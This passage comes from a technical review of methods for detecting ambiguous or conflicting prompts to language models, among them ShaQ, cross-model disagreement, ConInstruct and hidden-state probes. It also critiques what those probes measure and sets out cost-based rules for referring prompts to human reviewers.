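Lee and colleagues' method, ShaQ, has a model write out several readings of a prompt and compares the answers, rather than avoiding interpretation. For "How tall is the tallest building in the city?", the method finds two unclear phrases and writes two readings of each, which makes four combinations. The model then answers the question several times under each combination.

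The ambiguity score is the entropy of all the answers pooled together minus the average entropy within each combination. If the four combinations lead to four different answers, each given consistently, the pooled entropy is 2 bits and the entropy within each combination is zero, so the score is 2 bits. If the model splits evenly between the same two answers for every combination, both terms are 1 bit and the score is zero. In principle, the score separates ambiguity from lack of knowledge, which semantic entropy does not do.

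ShaQ also divides the score among the phrases. Clarifying one phrase can also clarify another, so a phrase's contribution depends on the order in which the phrases are clarified. In a story about a man in a suit who walks into a bank, learning that he is a robber makes it clear that the bank is not a riverbank. Suppose that clarifying phrase A alone removes 0.6 bits of entropy, clarifying phrase B alone removes 0.5 bits, and clarifying both removes 0.8. Phrase A contributes 0.6 if clarified first and 0.3 if clarified second, so its share is the average, 0.45. Phrase B's share, calculated the same way, is 0.35. This average over all possible orders is called a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly.

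On AmbigQA with GPT-4, ShaQ reached an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.61 for an earlier method that clarifies the whole question at once. The gap was much larger on AmbiEnt with GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.78 versus 0.55. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ShaQ scored 0.72. On AmbigQA with GPT-5.4-mini, however, the earlier method was slightly ahead, at 0.65 versus 0.64.

These results are consistent with Chen and colleagues' argument about paraphrases, because ShaQ has the model produce several readings on purpose, whereas a paraphrase can adopt one reading without anyone noticing. But ShaQ depends on the model first identifying the unclear phrase. That may be difficult when the problem is a missing fact, as in the ibuprofen question, where no word looks unclear.

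For human review, the breakdown by phrase could be more useful than a few extra points of AUROC. In a simulated medical interview, ShaQ marked the words "pretty dark" in a description of phlegm. The words could have meant infection or blood, and the doctor's next question was about blood. Reviewers have less to read when specific words are marked than when they receive only a score, such as 0.7, for the whole prompt.

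### Comparing several models

Someone who asks ten people once learns something different from someone who asks one person ten times. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, applied this idea to five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, taking two answers from each instead of ten from one. Their score has two parts:

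- uncertainty within the model = 1 − average similarity among its own answers
- disagreement between models = average similarity among its own answers − average similarity between its answers and those of the other models

The total uncertainty is the sum of the two parts. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time, so the similarity among its own answers is 1, but their similarity to the other models' answers is only 0.4. The first part is then 0 and the second is 0.6, so the total is 0.6. A method that samples only this model would find no uncertainty.

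Hamidieh and colleagues tested how well the score predicts wrong answers, not how well it detects ambiguous prompts. On short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains were smaller on tasks with many acceptable answers, where they warn that disagreement does not necessarily mean uncertainty.

That weakness might help find ambiguity. If one model always takes "the Giants" to be the football team and another always takes them to be the baseball team, only a comparison between models reveals the second reading. However, Hamidieh and colleagues interpret disagreement between models as lack of knowledge, which would be wrong for this question. More generally, according to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, Tomov and colleagues proved that scores based on repeated answers or several models are guaranteed to track lack of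 knowledge only when the question is unambiguous. A system that compares models could refer the Giants question to a person, but it couldn't determine whether that person needs to know about sport or about what the user meant.

### Asking whether the prompt is unclear

The simplest method is to ask a model directly, but this has worked poorly for ambiguous questions. Chen and colleagues asked models if a question was ambiguous and used the probability of a "yes" answer as the score. The average AUROC was 0.49 to 0.58, depending on the model family. Telling the model to reason about ambiguity first raised this to 0.57 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, still below both versions of their own detector. Lee and colleagues asked for a numerical probability of ambiguity and measured AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.52, even with models from 2025 and 2026.

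Telling a model which types of ambiguity to look for seems to help. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, wrote 30 business decisions, each containing three of four problems: missing context, vague terms, ambiguous wording and contradictions. They gave four models definitions and examples of each type, then asked them to name three per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 92%, GPT-5.1 88% and DeepSeek 3.2 83%.

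Those scores should be compared with a baseline of 75%, the accuracy of naming three of the four types at random. Every task also contained problems, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the models would find fault with a clear request. The differences between types are more informative. All four models recognised contradictions almost perfectly, but they had the most trouble with ambiguous wording. The models also wrote a question about each problem, and three management experts answered Gemini's questions. A reviewer could answer such questions too.

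### Detecting a conflict without reporting it

Contradictions are probably easier to detect than ambiguity because both conflicting statements are in the prompt. To recognise ambiguity, a model has to find a reading other than the one it has already adopted. ConInstruct, a benchmark that He and colleagues published in November 2025, gives the clearest evidence that models can find contradictions when asked.

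Its 100 base instructions cover emails, stories, plans, reviews, articles and answers to questions. Each contains six types of requirement: content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o wrote up to nine conflicting requirements for each instruction. Six kinds of conflict are between two requirements of the same type, such as two lengths. The other three are between a phrase and either a keyword, the content or the style. Human annotators corrected the results and revised doubtful cases, such as "150–200 words" with "brief". The researchers compared the resulting 864 single-conflict prompts with the 100 conflict-free originals.

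Asked whether a prompt contained conflicting requirements, DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 87.3%. The scores for the separate types of conflict make it possible to work out the two kinds of error:

| Model | Conflicts caught | Sound prompts flagged | Precision if one prompt in ten has a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 8% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 26% | 30% |

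Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed almost nothing but would give reviewers about three times as many false alarms. Conflicts between different types of requirement were harder to detect than conflicts within one type. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score was 74.6% on the former and 92.7% on the latter. Several open models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did worse than guessing.

The same models often did not mention conflicts when their task was to carry out the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the comparison (September 2025), alerted the user in 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36% of cases, and in the other 9% it mentioned the conflict but chose a solution itself. Qwen2.5-32B detected nearly every prompt that had more than two conflicts, but it usually wrote its answer without mentioning them.

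This gap is a good reason to flag prompts separately. An operator that relies on the model to mention conflicts in its answers would miss about half of those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can find. The operator can instead make a second call that only checks the prompt, and send the result to a reviewer. A different model can do the checking. For example, a company using a closed model could run DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, on every incoming prompt.

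Telling the main model to report conflicts works less well. The added instruction that led GPT-4o to question 40% of the sound prompts had a similar effect on the other three models He and colleagues tested. They questioned 82% to 96% of the prompts with one conflict, but also 22% to 53% of the sound ones. Users would have to deal with the needless questions, whereas a reviewer could dismiss a false alarm without the user noticing. Without the instruction, none of the four models asked needless questions about the sound prompts. An unprompted remark about a conflict is rare but fairly trustworthy, so a system should treat it as a flag too.

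The reviewer also needs to know which requirement the model dropped. When He and colleagues changed the order of conflicting requirements, the models tended to follow whichever came later. If an answer doesn't mention the conflict, the earlier requirement is therefore the first one to check.

ConInstruct covers plain contradictions within a single user message, with the conflicting requirement at the end. The F1 scores may not carry over to a system prompt of several pages that conflicts with a short request, or to two clinic letters that give different doses.

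### Cost, delay and access

Delay depends mainly on how many replies the system has to wait for and whether it can request them at the same time. The table assumes each method runs once per prompt, before anyone receives the answer.

| Method | Extra work per prompt | Main source of delay | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | One small calculation | Milliseconds, as with AU-Probe | Hidden states |
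| Asking a model | One reply, longer if the model reasons first | Little, if the check runs while the main model answers | Text |
| Semantic entropy | About ten answers, then comparisons between them | One round of answers, then grouping | Text; token probabilities in some versions |
| Fixed word changes | Up to 16 answers, then comparisons | One round of answers, then grouping | Text |
| Word changes guided by internals | Up to 17 answers, plus a calculation to choose the words | Choosing the words, then one round of answers | Model weights |
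| Semantic Volume | 20 rewrites and an encoder | Writing the rewrites | Text |
| ShaQ | Finding phrases, writing readings, several answers per combination | Several stages that have to run in order | Text |
| Several models | Two answers from each of five models, then comparisons | The slowest of the five models | Text from every model |

To use semantic entropy, a hospital with 1,000 questions a day would have to generate about 10,000 extra answers a day, most of them to questions that need no review. Checking each question once for conflicts would add 1,000 replies. To compare commercial models, the hospital would also have to send its patients' questions to several companies, a drawback the table doesn't show.

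## Whether the detectors measure ambiguity itself

Probes on hidden states usually separate ambiguous questions from clear ones with AUROCs above 0.95, while other detectors barely beat guessing on related questions. Chen and colleagues tested six detectors, none of which uses labelled examples, on 500 AmbigQA questions, each with a Wikipedia passage attached. Across three models, the AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.63.

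The passages may have hidden some of the ambiguity, so this is not a fair comparison with the probes. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap on a single set of questions. Their probes were right more than 90% of the time. A method that has the model rewrite the question more clearly and measures how much its uncertainty falls was right only 54% to 62% of the time.

The models may compute whether a question is ambiguous but make little use of the result when they answer. Or the probes, which were trained on labelled questions, may have learned to detect differences in how the researchers made the two classes. Having labels and hidden states doesn't guarantee high scores. Staliūnaitė and colleagues had both, and their classifiers reached only 0.71 to 0.73 on AmbigQA.

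### What else differs between the two classes

The case for the probes has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The ambiguous and clear questions differ only in ambiguity.
2. A probe separates them, even on questions absent from its training.
3. Therefore the probe detects ambiguity.

The second premise is well established. Liu and colleagues assert the first when they write that their pairs "differ only in ambiguity level". If that were true, the conclusion would follow, because ambiguity would be the only difference the probe could detect.

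The question pairs give reason to doubt that the detectors measure ambiguity itself. For AmbigQA, Zhang and colleagues paired each ambiguous question with a more specific version written by an annotator. "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" became "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" The SituatedQA pairs also add a time or place. The clear question therefore tends to be longer and to contain more names and dates. The style may differ too, since the ambiguous question came from someone typing into Google and the clear one from an annotator. For example, an ambiguous question about the prime minister of "iraq" lacks the capital letter that an annotator might have added.

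The differences are larger in CV-MedBench, where GPT-4o wrote the vague versions. In one pair, the clear question describes a pregnant woman with a urinary infection in 95 words, including her temperature, blood pressure and three other measurements. The vague version describes her in 37 words, with no numbers, as "generally okay". A program that looked for digits could tell these two questions apart. The human checkers judged whether the rewritten questions stayed on topic, were ambiguous and read fluently, but they did not compare length or style.

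In the examples from all three datasets, the clear question is the longer one, so a probe could be detecting length instead of ambiguity. This is only a hypothesis, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a test that would rule it out, such as pairs of equal length or a text-only baseline (a classifier trained on the same labels using only the words, not the model's hidden states).

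Question length could even produce a signal in a single number. Suppose one position in the hidden state is always 300 for the first token and close to zero for every other token. Zhang and colleagues average the hidden states over the whole question, so this position would average about 37.5 for a question of 8 tokens and 30 for one of 10. A probe that uses only this position, with a threshold between those two values, would label the shorter question ambiguous. However, some clear questions are shorter than some ambiguous ones, so length alone might not match the small probes' accuracy.

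The rash case also fits both explanations. The user's second message scored much lower than the first, and it was both clearer and longer (33 words compared with 16). Which explanation is right matters for human review, because a detector that responded to length would send reviewers many short, clear questions. It would also tend to miss a long, detailed message from a patient who forgot to mention a blood thinner.

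The layer where the signal appears also does not show whether a probe detects ambiguity or wording. On Gemma 7B, the one-number probe passed 90% accuracy by layer 2, which might suggest that it responds to wording if meaning emerges only in later layers. But *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recover each input token from its hidden state and found no smooth progression from wording to meaning. Wording can still affect the middle layers even where individual tokens are harder to recover, so a probe that works best in a late layer could also depend on wording.

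### What a text-only baseline can show

Kamiński and colleagues did run text-only baselines in their study of missing information, using a classifier that weighted each word by how often it occurred in a prompt and how rare it was elsewhere. On the maths and reading datasets, the probes' AUROCs were 0.44 to 0.72 higher than the classifier's.

Two of those datasets are especially useful because the two prompts in each pair differ very little. In one dataset, both prompts ask the same question, but the researchers replaced a paragraph needed for the answer in one prompt with the most similar paragraph that did not contain the answer. The other dataset consists of maths problems with small edits. The word classifier scored 0.48 on the first and 0.24 on the second. The 0.24 is well below 0.5, probably because the classifier had often trained on a nearly identical problem with the opposite label.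 The probes worked well on both datasets, so they were using more than vocabulary.

The results were very different for questions that nobody can answer, where the word classifier reached 0.94 on each of two datasets. In both, the answerable questions came from existing quiz collections and the unanswerable ones came from elsewhere, so style alone could reveal the label.

A flawed dataset can still contain a real signal. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that vocabulary could predict, probes on one of these datasets still scored 0.81 to 0.92. The probes also separated the questions that the word classifier had misclassified, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. The ambiguity probes might likewise respond to both length and ambiguity, but their published scores don't show how much each contributes.

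### Replies to the objection

Zhang and colleagues found that their probes transfer between AmbigQA and SituatedQA. When Liu and colleagues trained probes on one medical collection and tested them on two others, the AUROCs ranged from 0.86 to nearly 1, which makes it unlikely that the probes had just memorised the subjects or quirks of one collection. But within each study the pairs were built the same way, so any shortcut that method left would transfer too.

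Kamiński and colleagues show that transfer between datasets can be misleading. A word classifier trained on one of their two sets of unanswerable questions scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the other, without access to hidden states. Transfer would be more convincing if the clear questions in the target dataset were short and the ambiguous ones long, the reverse of the usual pattern.

A second reply is that the small probes have a low false-alarm rate on TriviaQA's quiz questions. These were not rewritten from ambiguous questions, so the probes don't need an annotator's edits to recognise a clear question. But the probes could still be relying on length. Quiz writers often add details so that only one answer fits, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how long the TriviaQA questions are. If they are about as long as the clear rewrites, a length detector would also leave most of them unflagged. Comparing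 the two lengths or measuring false alarms on only the shortest quiz questions would be an easy way to check this.

The third reply is that altering the one to three positions can stop a model from answering an ambiguous question. The reverse change made the models answer between 17% and 56% of the questions they had declined to answer. These positions therefore affect behaviour and don't just record the prompt's length.

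However, the altered positions could make a model reluctant to answer even if they don't represent ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues chose the direction of the change by comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones that the model had declined to answer or had queried, so the two groups differed in the model's willingness to answer as well as in ambiguity. They did not report how the same change affects the model's responses to clear questions. If it stopped the model from answering those just as often, reluctance would be the better explanation. Altering the same number of randomly chosen positions would also show whether the effect depends on these particular ones.

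### Misleading wording

A harder test uses prompts whose wording suggests the wrong label. Choo, Song and colleagues ran one in October 2026 (*Structured but Silent*), though on a different property. Their probes predicted whether a request to an AI agent needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. These three yes-or-no labels give eight combinations, so random guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time.

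The researchers trained the probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others. They then had GPT-5 write requests with misleading wording and kept 220 after Claude Sonnet 5 independently labelled and checked them. One request says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The request already contains the answer, although the title suggests that the agent has to check an inventory. The table shows how often each method got all three labels right.

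| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and short character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence encoder | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe lost more than a third of its accuracy but kept a clear lead over the text-only methods. The other three models gave similar results, with 58% to 62% on the misleading requests. The ordinary test alone would have made the probe look more reliable than it is. It would also have understated the probe's lead, which was 8 percentage points on ordinary requests and 22 on misleading ones.

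Accuracy on each label also depended on how the researchers had defined it. On misleading requests aimed at each label, the Llama probe was right 67% of the time about processing, 73% about outside information and 97% about changes to the world. The labelling rules based the last label on the literal verbs in the request, so it was partly a matter of vocabulary. For example, "find a hotel" counted as changing nothing even if the user meant to book one.

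Choo and colleagues also found a gap like the one between ambiguity probes and direct questions. When the models were given four examples and asked to classify the ordinary requests in words, they got all three labels right only 54% to 69% of the time. The probes had 1,600 examples, so the gap doesn't prove that the models contained information they could not express. The researchers also say that their data may contain other stylistic shortcuts.

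The same method would work for ambiguity. "On what date in 2012 did the Giants win the championship, and what was the score in the deciding game?" is long and specific but ambiguous, because the football team won the Super Bowl that February and the baseball team won the World Series in October. "Who wrote that play Hamlet?" is short and casual but has one answer. A probe that relied on length or detail would misclassify both questions.

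### Lessons from probes that predict correct answers

Researchers have studied probes for correct answers much more than probes for ambiguity, and have often found that high scores don't carry over to new settings. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that error detectors generalised between tasks that need the same skill, but saw no sign of a universal signal of truth. Servedio et al. (2025) point out that many earlier studies used artificial statements, which limits what they show about text a model writes itself.

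A probe can also track something that often accompanies a correct answer rather than correctness itself. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. They found that one kind of false answer produced hidden states much like those of true answers, and standard detectors failed on it. A probe meant to detect ambiguity could similarly respond to unfamiliar subjects instead.

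The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 labelled questions to find a direction in the hidden states that separates correct answers from incorrect ones, then tests it on 12 models. On three knowledge tests, letting the model choose an answer by letter was more accurate than using the direction in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26 percentage points. The direction beat a weaker baseline, based on the probability of each answer's full text, in 34 of the 36. Another version of the paper relies on the weaker baseline and is much more favourable to hidden states.

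Directions from the three knowledge tests were similar to one another but almost unrelated to the direction from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, the hidden states beat the model's own choices in 11 of the 12 models. But a direction that used the answers without the questions kept 96% of the accuracy, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage came from the answer text.

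Other studies measure how much hidden states add to simpler information. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best description of the prompt, a gain within the normal variation between test runs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports AUROC gains of 0.0016 to 0.0596 over information from the model's output. On one of its tasks, knowing only which item was in the question gave an AUROC of 0.98. The gain was larger in the study of conflicting instructions, where a description of the prompt scored 0.80 and the best probe scored 0.97.

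*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* also suggests why some properties are easier to detect than others. A model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its hidden states must encode that outcome somewhere. The correctness of an answer depends on the outside world, and the model need not represent it at all. Ambiguity also depends partly on facts outside the model, such as who is asking and what they need. A probe may therefore predict whether a model will produce a clarifying question more reliably than whether the prompt requires one.

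### A test that would decide the matter

A decisive test would use prompts that people wrote for their own purposes and researchers left unedited. Several people who work in the relevant field, such as five pharmacists, would read each prompt with the same context the model had. Each would write down every reasonable reading they saw and how they would answer it. Researchers would record how many of them gave more than one answer, instead of sorting the prompts into two classes, and could check whether the probe's score rises with that number.

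They would then match each prompt that most labellers found ambiguous with a clear one of the same length, on a similar subject and from the same kind of user. Matching for difficulty would also help, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting gaps in the model's knowledge. With 500 prompts in each class, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about ±0.03.

Other research already uses some of these controls. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) tested probes for the level of thinking a question demands, from simple recall upwards. The researchers checked that question length was similar across levels and compared the probes with two kinds of text-only classifier. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) controlled wording even more tightly by using invented words that can stand for different ordinary words. If "blick"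 could mean a lamp or a river, "She likes that blick, like all other things" would leave the meaning open, and replacing "things" with "rivers" would settle it without changing the sentence's length. Such sentences are too artificial to replace real prompts, but they could help show what a probe responds to.

Researchers could run a simpler version now, without collecting new labels. AmbigQA has about 6,800 questions that no annotator found ambiguous, and these are clear as people originally typed them. Researchers could test whether Zhang and colleagues' probes separate them from ambiguous questions of the same length. AmbigQA's annotators were inconsistent about what counted as ambiguous, so even a perfect detector would not match every label. A fall in accuracy from above 90% to near 50% would still be strong evidence that the probes had relied on the rewriting.

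The full test would need two kinds of text-only baseline, both trained on the same labels as the probe. One would use only length and word counts. If this baseline matched the probe, the probe's score would be no evidence that the probe detects ambiguity. If the probe did clearly better, and also handled long ambiguous prompts and short clear ones, the evidence that it detects ambiguity would be much stronger.

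The other baseline would be a capable language model trained to classify the text. It could match the probe by detecting actual ambiguity, since the hidden states are computed from the same text. Such a match would not count against the probe, but it would mean a hospital using a closed model could get the same flags without access to its hidden states.

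## Choosing which prompts go to a person

A hospital that can score every prompt still has to decide which ones a person will read. Suppose its assistant receives 10,000 prompts a day, 5% of them ambiguous, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. These figures are hypothetical, but a good detector could plausibly achieve that recall and false-alarm rate.

### Ten thousand prompts a day

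The detector flags 450 of the 500 ambiguous prompts and misses 50. It also flags 950 of the 9,500 sound ones. Reviewers therefore receive 1,400 prompts, only 32% of which are ambiguous. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 70 hours a day, or about nine people's full working day. More than 47 of those hours would go to prompts that needed no review.

| Ambiguous prompts | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Precision |
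|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 450 | 950 | 50 | 32% |
| 5% | 2% | 450 | 190 | 50 | 70% |
| 1% | 10% | 90 | 990 | 10 | 8% |
| 1% | 2% | 90 | 198 | 10 | 31% |
| 20% | 10% | 1,800 | 800 | 200 | 69% |

When ambiguity is rare, most of the review work comes from false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the number of flags drops by less than a quarter if the share of ambiguous prompts falls from 5% to 1%. When 5% of prompts are ambiguous, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% more than halves the work without adding any misses.

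ELCD's false-alarm rate ranged from under 3% to 45% depending on the model and the kind of conflict, so an operator can't assume a published rate will match its own. It can estimate its own rate by having people label 1,000 random prompts from its traffic. About 50 of those would be ambiguous and 950 sound, which is enough to measure the false-alarm rate to within 2 percentage points but recall only to within about 8.

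### A referral rule based on costs

Let p be the probability that a prompt has a problem, M the cost of missing the problem, C the cost of a review, and r the chance that the reviewer fixes the problem. Without a referral, the expected cost is p × M. With one, the operator always pays C and still loses M if the reviewer fails to fix a real problem, so the expected cost is C + p × (1 − r) × M. Referral is cheaper when

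p × r × M > C

If a review costs $2, a missed problem costs $50 and the reviewer fixes 80% of problems, a prompt should go to a person when p, the probability that it has a problem, is above 2 / (0.8 × 50) = 0.05.

In the hospital example, 5% is also the base rate, so the average prompt is exactly at the threshold. Reviewing all 10,000 prompts would cost $20,000 and prevent $20,000 of harm, for no net benefit. Reviewing only the 1,400 flagged prompts would cost $2,800 and prevent $18,000 of harm.

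The same detector can be useless when a miss costs more or less than this. If a miss costs only $5, the threshold rises to 50%, so the flagged prompts, which have a 32% chance of a problem, are not worth reading. If a miss costs $500, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Even the 8,600 unflagged prompts would then be worth reading, because 50 of them, or 0.6%, are ambiguous.

M also varies from prompt to prompt. According to *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people do not often ask for clarification when language is ambiguous, and most of the ambiguity in the conversations it examined seemed deliberate, to keep them efficient. A hospital could therefore set a high M for questions about drug doses and a low one for questions about visiting hours. A sensitive topic alone does not justify referral, because p may still be close to zero. *DiscernBench* (2026) gives the example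 of a routine, authorised library request with a security-related purpose. Two of the three AI agents assessing it recommended going ahead, but the system followed the third and escalated the request.

The rule assumes that a review never turns a good answer into a bad one. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops this assumption for a junior AI agent that can hand its work to a senior one, whose answer replaces its own. Just before finishing, the junior agent should escalate if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior agent's chance of being right, γ the cost of escalating and L the cost of an error. With q = 0.8, γ = 2 and L = 50, q − γ/L is 0.76, so the chance of an error has to exceed 24% rather than the rule's 5%. The difference arises because the senior agent would also replace some right answers with wrong ones. Human reviewers make such mistakes too, so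 5% is the lowest threshold these costs can justify.

### Why the scores have to be calibrated

The rule compares p with 0.05, so p has to match how often prompts with that score really have a problem. AU-Probe could fail under this rule even though it ranks prompts almost perfectly. With Qwen2.5-7B on unfamiliar medical specialties, its AUROC was 0.999, but its calibration error was 0.25, five times the referral threshold. If clear questions typically scored 0.2 instead of close to zero, the hospital would refer nearly all of its prompts, even if every ambiguous prompt scored higher.

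Liu and colleagues set AU-Probe's threshold at 0.5 because it was the most accurate of the five values they tried. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, but in the hospital a miss costs $50 and a false alarm $2. Calibration also worsened away from the training data, with a larger error for all four models on the unfamiliar specialties (0.18 to 0.25) than on MedQA (0.04 to 0.19).

A different base rate also changes what a score means. Half of the questions in Liu and colleagues' test sets are ambiguous, compared with one in 20 of the hospital's prompts. By Bayes' rule, dividing a score s by 1 − s gives the odds of ambiguity on an evenly split set, and multiplying those odds by 0.05/0.95 gives the odds in the hospital. A score of 0.5 then means a 5% chance of ambiguity, exactly the referral threshold, and the rash message's score of 0.82 means a 19% chance. The correction works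 only if the scores were accurate probabilities on the evenly split set and the hospital's prompts resemble the test questions.

An estimator can have low calibration error and still not help an operator choose which answers to check. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal et al., 2026) compares two imaginary estimators for a model that answers half of its questions correctly. One gives every answer a 0.5 chance of being correct. Its calibration error is zero, but the operator can't use its scores to choose between answers because they are all the same. The other gives correct answers 0.75 and wrong ones 0.25. Its calibration error is 0.25, but a threshold of 0.5 separates all the correct answers from the wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.9, every answer would go to a reviewer.

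The researchers therefore score an estimator by the value of the decisions it leads to, on a scale from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). They trained estimators on hidden states to predict whether a model's output was correct. On a task in which models call software tools, the best hidden-state estimator averaged 0.88 over six models, versus 0.78 for the best alternative, even though its calibration error was higher (0.06 versus 0.02). An operator choosing between detectors should likewise compare the total loss from misses and reviews at its own threshold.

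Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair with labelled prompts. The operator groups a random sample by score and replaces each score with the share of problem prompts in its group. In the imaginary table of 100 prompts from the introduction to AUROC, the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.83, 0.50, 0.19 and 0.02. A referral threshold of 0.05 would then send 40 prompts to a person, compared with 24 at the original threshold of 0.5.

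### From the reject option to learning to defer

The cost rule is a version of one Chow derived in 1970. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces most later work on abstention to Chow's rule. Chow's classifier may decline to answer at a fixed cost, and should do so when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of declining. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that the rule is optimal if whoever takes over is always right. In the hospital, that assumption would mean setting r to 1, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.04.

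Selective prediction concerns only which questions a system answers and how often those answers are wrong, not the person who takes over the rest. The share of questions it answers is its coverage, and the error rate among those answers is its selective risk. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model checked its own answers to a set of multiple-choice questions. At 80% coverage, its error rate was 27.1% when these self-checks selected the questions, compared with 36.9% when a score based on token probabilities did. On TruthfulQA the improvement was smaller, from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a different probability-based score lowered the error rate further, to 37.5%.

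Whether an error rate of 27.1% is acceptable depends on the stakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) measures this with

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − τ)

where τ is the accuracy that the operator requires and answering nothing has a utility of zero. With 80% coverage and 27.1% risk, the utility is 0.18 if τ is 0.5 but −0.14 if τ is 0.9. For the stricter task, the system would do better to withhold every answer.

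Current methods can also set the threshold to meet a target error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) measures the error rate at each possible threshold on labelled questions, adds a margin for chance, and picks the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions while staying within the target. If 10 of 200 answers are wrong, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be as high as 8%, so that threshold would meet a target of 10% but not 6%. The target applies to wrong answers, so the method would need labels for ambiguity before it could limit how many ambiguous prompts reach the model.

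Learning to defer takes the expert's accuracy into account when choosing which cases to refer. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) dates the first such framework to 2018 and explains that a constant penalty for rejection ignores how good the expert is. During training, the system incurs a penalty for the model's error if it keeps a case and for the expert's error if it defers, so it learns which cases the expert handles better. Early methods trained the model and the referral rule together, but later ones can learn a rule for a fixed model, which suits an operator that can't retrain its language model.

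In the cost rule, r then varies between prompts. Two prompts might each have a 30% chance of being ambiguous and a miss cost of $50. The first is about a drug dose. A pharmacist might settle 90% of such problems, so referring it is worth 0.3 × 0.9 × $50 = $13.50. The second is about "the Giants", and the pharmacist can only guess which team the user means. If guessing settles 10% of such problems, referring it is worth $1.50, which is less than the review costs. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) states the more general principle that a system should defer cases that are ambiguous in a way that favours the expert.

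### When reviewers are few or slow

If the hospital's reviewers can read only 600 prompts a day, the 1,400 daily flags add 800 to the backlog every day. A fixed threshold takes no account of this. The cost of a referral should include the delay D that it causes for other prompts:

p × r × M > C + D

If adding one more prompt to the queue causes delay that costs $6, the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.20. It should fall again when the queue empties.

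Content moderation has faced this problem for years. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Their method estimates the harm a post would cause if no one reviewed it, and adds the post to the review queue only if a weighted version of that harm exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, it did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. Waiting also reduces the value of a review, because most of a post's audience may already have seen it.

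*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The method samples 20 answers to each question and uses the share that agree as a confidence score. The best policy defers a question when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the future cost of a longer queue, so it defers fewer questions as the backlog grows.

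The experiments also show that agreement between a model's answers can be a badly calibrated score. When all 20 answers to a MedMCQA exam question agreed, accuracy was 79% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 68% for a smaller one. A policy that treated agreement as the true probability of being correct incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best method, which learned the real accuracy from completed reviews. The simple policy was competitive on one set of maths questions, where the smaller model's score was nearly calibrated.

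When a system learns from reviews, the operator finds out whether an answer was right only if someone reviewed it. If a few early reviews make the model look more reliable than it is, the system stops referring similar prompts and the operator never discovers the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming low accuracy until enough reviews have come in. A hospital could also send reviewers a small random sample of unflagged prompts. Their study assumes that experts always give the correct answer, so it doesn't cover mistakes by tired or hurried reviewers.

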